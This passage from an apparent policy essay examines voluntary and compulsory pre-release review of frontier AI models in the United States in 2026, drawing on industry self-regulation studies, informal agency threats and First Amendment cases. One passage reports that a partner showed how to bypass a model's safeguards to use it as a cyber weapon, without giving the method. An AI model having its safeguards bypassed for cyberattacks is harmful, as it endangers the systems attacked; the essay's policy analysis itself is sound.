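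The incentive to free ride can be strong. Suppose a law would cost each of five companies 100, and careful testing would cost a company 30 and cut the chance of the law by ten percentage points. A company that tests saves, on average, 10 for itself and 40 for the others, so it is better off not testing, even though the five together would gain 20. A company that stood to lose 400 from the law would test anyway, because its own saving would be 40. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, make a similar point about Du Pont, which was so large that it had reason to join Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, whatever smaller firms did.

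An industry can do little about members that fail to do their share. Lenox points out that antitrust law prevents firms from jointly boycotting a competitor, and that a member facing punishment can leave the programme.

Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, each with a great deal to lose, so we should expect most of them to join, as they have. Free riding is more likely in the work they do after joining. A developer that spends an extra month looking for dangerous behaviour in its model delays only its own release, but its competitors also benefit when the industry looks responsible. Companies outside the leading group may not join at all. Craig McDonogh, founder of the consultancy Ethicore Advisors, expects those that do less testing to decline review and face no consequences, according to PPC Land.

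### Joining for cover

A company with a poor safety record can have more reason to join a programme than a company with a good one. Lenox compares membership to insurance. After an accident, a member can tell a court that it followed the same practices as the rest of the industry, and accident-prone firms are the most likely to need that defence. If nobody screens or expels members, these firms will join for the programme's good name, a problem known as adverse selection. Members may also put in less effort after joining, because membership protects them whether or not they make the effort.

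Lenox bases this argument on several studies, including one with Jennifer Nash comparing four trade-association programmes and his work with King on Responsible Care, which dirtier firms tended to join. Similarly, ski areas that took part in the American ski industry's Sustainable Slopes programme were more likely than others to get poor marks on a scorecard compiled by conservation groups. The programme had no outside oversight and no sanctions for poor performance, according to research by Jorge Rivera of George Washington University described in High Country News.

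King and Lenox say a shared code creates a "smoke screen" by making firms look alike. Without one, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to identify the bad ones. Responsible Care required certain management practices but let firms choose their own targets and assess their own progress. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Other scholars think that shaming, shared norms and the exchange of good methods can change firms without formal penalties. King and Lenox tested both views, and their results favoured the sceptical one.

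Developers should find it harder to hide weak safeguards behind government testing, because CAISI examines the model itself instead of relying on the developer's own assessment. It even helps if the riskiest developers join, since their models most need testing. But taking part can still hide poor performance for as long as outsiders can't judge it, and officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. Customers and voters may therefore learn that a developer took part without learning how its model did, and a developer with weak safeguards can then get the same credit as one with strong safeguards.

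McDonogh expects the opposite selection effect, with careful companies joining to collect the government's endorsement.

### The argument for compulsory vetting

Some critics conclude that the United States should make review compulsory. Sexton (2026) argues for this in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way. He points out that the country vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and says a frontier model that fails its review should not be released. At present, he writes, developers "can walk away at any time". He also argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models reliably, and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

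These complaints need different remedies. A law could stop developers from leaving, while a larger budget would make CAISI better at finding problems. For developers that already cooperate, the budget may matter more. If CAISI is too small to find much, a company risks little by submitting its model and can easily take part for show.

Sexton considers two ways to run a compulsory system. In one, CAISI would decide whether a model is safe to release. This would be straightforward, but government agencies can take years to act, and a president could block releases for reasons unrelated to safety. In the other, the government would license private auditors, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. But developers would pay these auditors, who might be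 lenient with them. Sexton also objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. A legal duty to undergo review could therefore also produce compliance for show.

In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programmes for advertising and other fields, argues that the government's arrangement falls short even of self-regulation. It says review lets government and industry exchange information and identify risks, but accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and some way of checking whether companies keep their commitments. The organization has an interest in promoting the kind of programme it runs, but the distinction is sound. Section 3 of the order, for example, doesn't define a passing result.

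The administration circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The September accord includes outside auditors, which is part of what BBB National Programs asks for, but the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

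### When the alternative is no law

Supporters of voluntary review can reply that sceptics are comparing it with a law that Congress was never likely to pass. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describe such a case in American climate policy. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxing energy. Industry organized a coalition of 1,400 lobbies against the tax and won exemption after exemption until the White House gave up. That October the administration published a plan based on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told Lyon and Maxwell that the agency typically used such programmes where it had no authority to regulate. On this account, the voluntary programmes came after the tax had failed, so they can't have stopped it.

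Voluntary programmes could make the next law harder to pass. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the regulator offers companies a subsidized voluntary programme if a proposed tax fails to pass. Companies that expect the subsidy have an extra reason to defeat the tax, and Fleckinger and Glachant note that such programmes can be socially harmful in this model.

The reply is fairly strong for AI in mid-2026, when compulsory review had no clear legal basis. Meanwhile, government testers were gaining experience and developers were getting used to handing over unreleased models, both of which a later law would need. McDonogh thinks voluntary review will become expected, then standard and finally mandatory. Even without a new law, courts and regulators often refer to voluntary standards when they judge whether a company behaved reasonably, as BBB National Programs points out.

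Weak programmes can also get stronger. Responsible Care began without effective outside inspection or a way to punish members that ignored its standards. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise, and cites a federal government report that credits their work. If he is right, the programme improved after researchers used data on members and non-members to expose its failings. Outsiders would find it much harder to expose failings in AI review while the framework and CAISI's recent findings remain private.

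### What would tell the two accounts apart

The two accounts predict different responses from companies when a legislator proposes to require exactly what they already do voluntarily. Developers that test carefully and intend to continue should accept such a law, because they would lose little and it would bind competitors that do less. Developers that value the voluntary arrangement because it lets them cut back later should oppose it.

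The bill would have to match current practice closely, because a company might have good reasons to oppose a stricter one, or might support a weaker one to replace tougher state laws. The September accord is a convenient source for the text, since its signatories have already accepted that its steps might one day become law. A bill containing only those steps would be a fair test if observers looked at lobbying as well as public statements, because a company can endorse a bill in public while its trade association works to defeat it.

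## The case that unwritten threats damage cooperation

A company can work out what a written rule requires, and can go to court if officials demand more, but it has to guess what an unwritten threat requires. Critics on the left and on the libertarian right think this was the main fault in American AI policy in 2026. In their view, the government had plenty of power over developers but used it in ways that gave them little reason to expect good treatment in return for cooperation. If they are right, making the same threats stronger would not help.

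### Guessing what would satisfy officials

The June export controls are the critics' main example. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay on the episode, argues that Anthropic had good reason to think it could release Fable without the government's explicit approval. The company had announced Mythos nearly 60 days before Trump signed the executive order, the voluntary testing programme didn't exist yet, and official statements seemed to encourage releases. In a statement quoted in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Anthropic said the letter imposing the controls gave no specific details of the security concern.

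Other developers learned little more when the controls ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, which leaves the next company without clear guidance. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders can't tell whether the August framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to any company that also works with UK AISI.

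Uncertainty doesn't always make companies do less, though. Take the earlier example, in which safety effort *a* costs a company *a*² and refusing to cooperate has an expected cost of 75. Suppose officials leave a company alone if its effort reaches some standard, and otherwise treat it as if it had refused. A company that knows the standard is 5 supplies 5 units. If it knows only that the standard lies between 4 and 6, it supplies 6 to be safe. But if the standard could be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, the company's expected cost is

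*a*² + 75 × (1 − *a*/10)

which is lowest at 3.75 units. Extra effort now buys too little protection to be worth the money. Slight vagueness can therefore make a company more careful, while extreme vagueness makes it do less than it would under a clear standard of average strictness. The critics' argument depends on American developers being in the second situation. That seems likely for June, when no standard existed, but less so for companies that officials have since briefed on the framework.

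### Punishing one company and sparing another

Officials can also use an unwritten threat selectively. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order after a call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar to Fable. A week after the controls, Trump told Axios (2026) that he had seen Anthropic as a national security threat "a week ago, maybe", but no longer did. He had come away from the G7 summit thinking that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "nice" and "smart".

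None of this proves that politics caused the controls. The warning about Fable reportedly came from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but is also one of its major investors, so it had reasons not to invent a problem. But a company that suspects punishment depends on its relations with the White House will put its effort into those relations instead of testing, even if it is wrong. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) reports that within a day of the executive order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

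The same article gives a reason to doubt that the largest developers will stop cooperating. Companies confident of their access to officials may gain more from influencing case-by-case decisions than from a comprehensive law. The harm would then fall mainly on smaller competitors and the public.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines that, before an election, officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but reject the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but with no published criteria or list of partners, outsiders would have trouble finding out.

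### How a threat broke up a European freight agreement

A threat can also disrupt an agreement that companies have nearly reached by themselves. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes such a case in European freight transport, based partly on 18 interviews.

Until the early 1990s, freight moved around Europe in many incompatible containers. The standard international shipping container wasted space when loaded with European pallets, and companies had built their warehouses and assembly lines around those pallets. Each branch of the transport industry therefore used containers that suited its own needs. Road hauliers wanted light containers to save fuel, for example, while barge operators wanted containers they could stack. Workers often had to unload and reload goods at borders or when switching between forms of transport.

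In the mid-1990s, companies that combined rail and road transport started work on a common standard in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement on two containers, one long and one short. The design could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 for the comparable international container, and cranes could lift it from above and stack it.

In 2003, the European Commission tried to help by proposing to recognize the committee's design as an official European standard, which companies would be free to ignore. But it also hinted at further legislation requiring or encouraging companies to use the design, and never explained what that would involve. Rumours spread that governments would offer tax incentives, or that owners would have to retire every other type of container after a few years. At a public forum, the Commission avoided all questions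 on the subject. Companies took the threat seriously anyway, because the Commission had broad powers over transport and its transport department was known for imposing legislation on the industry.

Companies that had ignored the committee now joined it, either to change the standard or to block it. The consensus collapsed, and CEN never called a vote. Opponents also lobbied politicians. Barge operators complained that many barges would fit only three of the new containers side by side instead of four, a 25% loss of capacity. The Council, which represents national governments, dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. The European Parliament endorsed it but narrowed the container to suit deep-sea ships, which would have made it unusable for pallets.

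The Commission withdrew its proposal in March 2008. By then it had also reinterpreted its rules on vehicle dimensions to permit a 45-foot container that it had expected companies to phase out. In a later version of the study, Meyer (2013) attributes both the failure of self-regulation and the relaxation of the rules to the Commission's threat.

Meyer thinks the usual theory wrongly assumes that companies always want to avoid legislation. Some want a law that favours their own technology, and the rail and road group may well have welcomed one. He also thinks self-regulation tends to succeed in small groups whose members want similar things. A threat raises the stakes, so companies that would otherwise have stayed away join with conflicting demands. Carrying out the threat may also require the consent of a parliament or a council, and each gives opponents another chance to stop it.

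### How far the freight case carries

Meyer's timeline supports his account, because the new opponents arrived after the Commission stepped in. But the committee had reached its preliminary agreement almost six years earlier and still had no final standard, so the effort might have stalled without any threat. A final standard also wouldn't have achieved much unless other companies adopted it. Barge operators had a real grievance and could have refused to carry the new containers even if nobody had threatened them.

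The case is also weaker evidence against unwritten threats than it appears. The Commission's vagueness fed the rumours, but opponents defeated the proposal mainly through formal lawmaking, in the Council and the Parliament. The same companies would probably have lobbied the same politicians against a clear written bill requiring everyone to use the new container.

Pre-release review differs from freight because developers don't have to agree with one another. Each can make its own arrangement with CAISI, and the Commerce Department can restrict a model by letter, without a vote that opponents could win. Meyer's account applies better to standards that companies must write together. If officials hinted that the auditing rules in the September accord would soon bind everyone, smaller companies and developers of open models would have a strong reason to join the discussions and resist terms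 that the largest developers had found easy to accept.

The paper and plastics industries, by contrast, organized themselves after a threat. Meyer argues only that a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation. He doesn't conclude that governments should leave industry alone.

### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress bases its charge of de facto licensing on the combination of the June controls, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and a July press report that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a full release. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy and to one president having sole control over releases, particularly a president with a record of retaliating against opponents.

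Libertarians reached a similar diagnosis within days of the controls. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argue that the controls were worse than the drug-style approval system they had already opposed. They compare the controls to the Food and Drug Administration suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why. They expect companies to deliberately delay new models if this continues. A supporter of strong threats might welcome the delay if companies used it for testing. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) also quotes Thierer's worry about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors".

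Chilson and Thierer accuse Anthropic of stirring up panic about AI. They suspect that the company could benefit, because the government has now set a precedent for the licensing that Anthropic favours. They and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace the current arrangement with a law, though the two groups would probably disagree about how restrictive the law should be.

The charge was literally true for Anthropic for a time. Lutnick's letter required the company to get government approval before offering the two models to foreigners, and warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). The charge is harder to judge for other developers. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release its model. But David Sacks, the former White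 House AI adviser, says officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in Fable or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. If so, a developer turned down a request and lost its product soon afterwards, and its competitors could reasonably treat the next request as an order.

### What the First Amendment forbids

American courts have put some limits on informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that pressed distributors not to carry books it found objectionable. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Court held that officials may not suppress speech by threatening legal sanctions or other coercion.

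The Court unanimously reaffirmed this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, had pushed insurers to cut ties with it because of its gun advocacy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official cannot "do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. Officials may still criticize and try to persuade. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's authority and tone, any reference to consequences, and the recipient's response, with no single factor being decisive, according to The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*.

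The government's request to OpenAI has some of these features. It came from officials who had just used severe powers against a competitor, and the company complied. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect expression, and courts haven't settled how far AI models count as expression. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists machine speech and expressive software among the novel questions governments must face before they restrict AI development. Officials would also argue that they were restricting the model because it is a hacking tool, not because of any opinions it might express.

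The precedents would fit better if officials allowed a model's release only on the condition that its political answers were changed, which the Center for American Progress fears they could do in secret. They would also fit if Anthropic could show that officials had punished it for its public positions, because it could then rely on its own right to speak without proving that a model has one. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Still, a threat made purely for safety reasons probably falls outside these cases.

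A company may struggle to get a court to review an informal threat. Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency has sometimes advised government buyers not to deal with a company until it resolves the complaint in the letter. When companies sued, the agency argued that it had not yet taken any action that a court could review.

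Formal orders are easier to challenge in court than informal requests. According to Rasser, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the export controls within two weeks, arguing that no statute authorized them. Rozenshtein found the legal basis for the controls plausible but thought it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. The government's harshest measure was therefore also the easiest to challenge, while a court would have very little to examine in its request to OpenAI.

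### Wu's defence of agency threats

The law professor Tim Wu defended informal threats in *Agency Threats* (2011), arguing that they suit fast-changing industries where the facts are unclear. An agency that writes a binding rule too early may lock in a mistake for years, but waiting lets companies establish their practices without any public say. A threat lets the agency act quickly and change its mind later. Wu thinks threats are much harder to justify in settled industries.

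Frontier AI fits Wu's description about as well as any industry could, since a model may be out of date before an agency can finish a rule about it. The June controls also support his point about flexibility, because the government lifted them within three weeks. Even Thierer agreed with Wu that formal rules lag behind technology, and in a 2022 paper for the American Enterprise Institute described informal, collaborative "soft law" as the new normal for fast-moving technology. In 2026 Thierer objected to arbitrary force, which soft law doesn't have to involve.

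Brito thinks Wu offers a false choice between a threat and a premature rule, because agencies can also investigate, hold workshops or use emergency rulemaking. He adds that officials who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to make a good threat. In one of Wu's own examples, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told internet providers in a 2004 speech to respect certain freedoms of their users. The commission then investigated a small telephone company for blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to settle. Courts later found repeatedly that the commission had no authority to impose such rules. Wu himself presumes that threats are abusive when agencies use them to get around explicit limits set by Congress.

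Brito also describes Maxfield & Oberton, which sold small magnetic balls as a desk toy. The company changed its labels and arranged a voluntary recall when the Consumer Product Safety Commission raised concerns, but he says the commission's threats eventually drove it out of business. A story like this would make other companies doubt the value of cooperating. But children had swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages, so the example doesn't show that the commission was wrong to act.

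Wu's defence covers only part of what happened in 2026. In the passages Brito quotes, Wu says that threats should specify the behaviour an agency wants and warn of what may follow. The request to OpenAI did specify what officials wanted, but before the June controls, developers had no public standard for what kind of flaw would make them lose a model.

### The argument that the danger could not wait

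Officials say they had no time for a more orderly process. Sacks says a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon. Officials also worried that China might have had access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts.

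Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. If the officials were right about the danger, waiting to write a rule would have been reckless. They could also reasonably have withheld the technical details, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers.

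But part of the urgency came from the lack of a process. In May, after Trump called off the first signing of the executive order, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that the White House would have to improvise under pressure when a serious AI cyber threat arrived, and would probably overreach. The controls came 17 days later.

The emergency also can't explain why officials stayed silent after it ended. The Atlantic Council accepts that the government might still have restricted Fable under better rules, but wants the government to publish its criteria for such restrictions, even if some technical details remain classified. Sexton notes that the administration lifted the restrictions without saying what had made the model safe.

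## What environmental programmes achieved under the threat of regulation

Most of the quantitative evidence on voluntary commitments comes from pollution programmes. Japanese local governments were using such programmes in the 1960s, and the United States started in 1991. The American programmes are easier to evaluate because companies with ten or more employees that produce certain toxic chemicals must report their emissions, whether or not they have joined a programme. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects these reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory, which lets researchers compare members with non-members.

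Even with these data, economists have disagreed for more than twenty years about what the best-known programme achieved. It is hard to separate the programme's effect from selection effects and from cuts that companies were already making.

### The 33/50 programme

The EPA's first voluntary programme, 33/50, aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. In early 1991 the agency wrote to the 509 companies with the largest releases, which produced over three-quarters of the total. It eventually invited 10,167 companies. Only 1,294 joined, but they accounted for 58.8% of releases in 1990, according to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008).

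Joining committed a company to very little. It had to file a plan, and more than 82% of members named specific targets, but the EPA could not enforce those targets. A company could also drop out without penalty, and it counted as a member even if only one of its factories took part (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*). In return for joining, it got a certificate and a mention in the EPA's annual reports.

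Officially there was no threat either, since the EPA promised to treat members and non-members alike, but companies seem to have doubted this. Innes and Sam found that companies that had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990 were 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995 membership had cut the chance of a new enforcement action by 44% and the rate of inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, on top of any relief that members earned by polluting less.

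Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by more than 52% between 1990 and 1996, about twice as fast as releases of other chemicals in the database. Members of the programme cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3%, and non-members cut theirs by 42.9%.

### How prior trends and selection change the answer

The gap between those last two figures, about 16 percentage points, depends heavily on which companies are compared, so it may not reflect the effect of joining.

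| Comparison | Members' cut | Non-members' cut | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies, 1990–96 (Innes and Sam) | 59.3% | 42.9% | 16.4 |
| 212 manufacturers, 1991–95 (Innes and Sam) | 50.4% | 33.9% | 16.5 |
| 7,430 companies in the EPA's records, 1991–95 (Vidovic and Khanna) | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 |
| 368 publicly traded companies, 1991–95 (Vidovic and Khanna) | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 |

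The last row matters because most studies need financial data, which are available mainly for publicly traded companies. Among those companies, the ones that ignored the EPA's invitation did slightly better than the ones that accepted it.

Non-members also made large cuts in every row, so much of the members' improvement would probably have happened anyway. Other laws also gave firms reason to cut pollution. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit toxic air pollution. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied manufacturers from 19 industry groups and concluded that the whole decline from 1991 to 1995 came from a trend independent of the programme. The programme had attracted some of the worst polluters but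 hadn't changed what they did.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, had corrected for selection and found instead that joining led to a significant fall in the chemical industry's releases between 1991 and 1993. Innes and Sam put that fall at less than 19%. Members also earned less on their investments in the short run, which suggests that they were spending real money.

Innes and Sam's own estimate is much larger. In their sample of 319 manufacturers, joining the programme reduced releases by more than 45% of the average member's 1990 level, with most of the effect in the first year. Members' releases fell by only about half in total, so an effect this size would mean that members would have cut very little without joining, while non-members were cutting by a third.

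Between 1988 and 1990, before the programme began, the companies that later joined cut their releases by 18.5%, compared with 35.5% for those that didn't. Non-members had therefore passed the 33% target before anyone could join. Members then overtook them, but they might have caught up without the programme, because a company that has put off cheap improvements has more of them left to make.

Another problem is that Innes and Sam measure releases in pounds, weighted for toxicity, and the average member released almost eight times as much as the average non-member. Suppose a member releasing 900,000 pounds and a non-member releasing 116,000, roughly the two averages, both cut their releases by 40% for reasons unrelated to the programme. The member cuts 360,000 pounds and the non-member about 46,000. A model in which every company follows the same yearly trend in pounds would attribute the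 difference, equal to 35% of the member's releases, to the programme. Innes and Sam control for the number of employees and factories, which may remove some of this distortion, but their figure is probably still too high.

Their correction for selection also has a weakness. They first estimate how likely each company was to join, given its size, its record with inspectors and other traits. They then use the unexplained part of its decision to adjust for unrecorded factors, such as a manager's existing plan to replace a dirty process. This method works best with variables that affect joining but have no direct effect on pollution. Past enforcement actions are among the variables they use for this purpose, but these may not qualify, because a company that inspectors had recently punished had a reason to clean up with or without the programme.

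### Looking inside member companies

In a 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna tried to avoid these problems by comparing factories that belonged to member companies. Of the 2,034 factories, 126 had made their own commitment to the EPA. Those factories cut their releases by 46.3% and the others by 42.8%. The difference was not statistically significant after allowing for each factory's past emissions and likelihood of committing.

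But this design probably understates the programme's effect. A company could keep its promise by cleaning up factories that had made no commitment of their own, so the programme may also have improved the comparison group. With only 126 committed factories, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

Two other studies of factories disagree. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, found no decline in emissions due to participation, but lacked data on which factories had taken part and assumed that every factory of a member company had. Bi and Khanna (2012) had those data and found a significant decline. Their comparison group included factories of companies that never joined, which avoids the contamination in Vidovic and Khanna's design but leaves more of the differences between members and non-members in the comparison.

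Comparing members with non-members may also miss a programme's benefits to non-members, which can copy cleaner methods from members. *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) reports that some reviewers, including Coglianese and Borck (2009) in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, think such spillovers explain why some studies find no effect. Inspectors who spend less time on members can also spend more time on non-members. Either effect would improve non-members' performance and narrow the gap between the groups.

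Zhang and Khanna argue that the average hides opposite reactions by heavy and light polluters. A heavy polluter that joins attracts scrutiny and risks a reputation for greenwashing, so it has to improve, whereas a light polluter can join for the goodwill and then make less effort to cut emissions. In their preferred sample, members above a certain level of emissions released 55.3% less than they would have outside the programme, while members below it released 113.4% more. Without the threshold, the estimated average cut was 24.9%. The increase among light polluters is a fragile result, because it disappeared when Zhang and Khanna included factories that joined after 1991.

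Published estimates of what 33/50 achieved range from no effect to a cut of more than 40%. A moderate effect seems more likely than none, given what Khanna and Damon found in one industry and Bi and Khanna found across factories. But nobody has established its size, even though the target was clear, reporting was compulsory and researchers could compare members with thousands of non-members.

### Responsible Care

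The chemical industry ran its own programme, Responsible Care, under the threat of new legislation after the Bhopal disaster. Lenox notes that the trade association hoped to avoid costly government intervention by showing legislators that the industry could police itself. Such a law would have bound every chemical company, so an individual member had little to fear from doing less than its share.

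King and Lenox found that members tended to be dirtier than the rest of the industry to begin with and then improved more slowly. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that many members were doing next to nothing, which cancelled out the progress of large companies such as DuPont (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). The research he described covered about 1,500 companies.

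A slow-improving member might have improved even more slowly outside the programme, so this comparison alone can't show that membership did harm. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by using instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't themselves affect pollution at the factory under study. Conditions at the company's other factories are one candidate, because they can influence the head office's decision without changing how this factory operates. Researchers can then estimate the effect of membership using only the differences in membership that come from these outside factors, rather than from the factory's own character.

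Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. By Zhang and Khanna's summary, members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme. This would fit King and Lenox's suspicion that the public was putting much more pressure on non-members, and that membership sheltered a company from demands its competitors had to meet. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger conclude that governments should not yet rely on self-regulation that lacks outside certification and penalties.

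This is the strongest evidence for the sceptics, although it covers only pollution. Responsible Care also had a code on production safety, and a company that neglected pollution could still have taken safety seriously.

### Early and late joiners among electric utilities

Climate Challenge asked American electric utilities to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily. It was one of the programmes that followed Congress's rejection of a compulsory alternative, the Clinton administration's energy tax. Zhang and Khanna report that an evaluation published in 2000 found the programme ineffective.

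Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that utilities that joined early were more likely to make substantive changes, while those that joined late were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. An average across all members can obscure this difference. For example, if 20 early members cut emissions by 10% and 60 late members of the same size cut nothing, the average cut is 2.5%, which a researcher could easily mistake for no effect.

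Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that the two groups behaved differently because they faced different institutional pressures. That makes the date of joining a rough sign of a company's motives. A company that helps to set up a programme may want to influence policy and may have its own plans to carry out. One that joins after most of its competitors may mainly want to avoid standing out.

The American AI agreements also came in two waves, and the second followed officials' talk of compulsory vetting. The utilities' record is a weak reason to watch the later signatories more closely, because a late joiner that hands over a model with its safeguards removed has done something that most utilities never had to do.

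### The European carmakers' agreement

A law later replaced the European car industry's voluntary agreement on carbon dioxide emissions. In March 1998, the European manufacturers' association, ACEA, committed to lowering the average emissions of its members' new cars from 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. The agreement also set an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Japanese and Korean manufacturers signed similar commitments with a deadline of 2009.

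The target applied to the association's combined fleet. A manufacturer of heavy cars could fall short and leave the others to make up the difference, so the association could miss its target without any one member clearly breaking a promise.

In February 2007 the European Commission acknowledged progress towards 140 grams but said that Europe would miss its wider goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. In April 2009 the European Parliament and Council adopted binding limits in *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) gives these limits as nominally 130 grams by 2015 and 95 by 2020, and calls the voluntary commitment a failure.

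According to Transport & Environment, a campaign group that favoured strict limits, manufacturers spent 2008 introducing ranges of fuel-saving cars, such as Volkswagen's BlueMotion and Ford's Econetic. The group attributes this to the approaching law, record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. All three arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell how much the law contributed. Still, manufacturers that had missed a voluntary target after ten years put new technology on sale quickly once they had stronger reasons to do so.

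Sceptics who worry that voluntary agreements forestall regulation can point to the eleven years between this agreement and the regulation. Supporters can reply that the agreement gave officials a target, a test and years of data, which exposed its shortcomings and made a law easier to write. The measurements were precise enough for officials to correct them by 0.7% for a change in the test procedure, as the European Commission (2009) explained when it stopped monitoring the old commitments.

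No one can say what manufacturers would have done without the agreement, because the three associations together represented most of the market, which left no good comparison group. Research on frontier AI has the same problem.

### Whether threats bring companies in

There is fairly good evidence that threats raise participation. In addition to Innes and Sam's evidence on companies with enforcement records, Khanna and Damon found that avoiding future liability and compliance costs gave chemical companies a strong incentive to join 33/50. Bi and Khanna found that factories with more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to take part, as did Gamper-Rabindran. Vidovic and Khanna, however, found that among factories whose parent companies had already joined, regulatory pressure generally did not predict which ones would make their own commitment. The pressure may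 have worked mainly on head offices, which received the EPA's letters.

Even under this kind of threat, only about 13% of invited companies joined 33/50. Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* notes that the participants in any one industry were few but produced a large share of emissions. The EPA could get most of the benefit by persuading the biggest polluters, much as the White House can cover most frontier models by persuading a handful of developers.

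Companies also need to believe that officials will stand by an agreement. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compares cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and finds that negotiated agreements went ahead where regulators could credibly commit to the objectives. Such commitments were less believable in political systems that divide power among many bodies and let many groups take part in policymaking. The United States is the clearest example of a system that does both.

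### Separating the effect of joining from the effect of the threat

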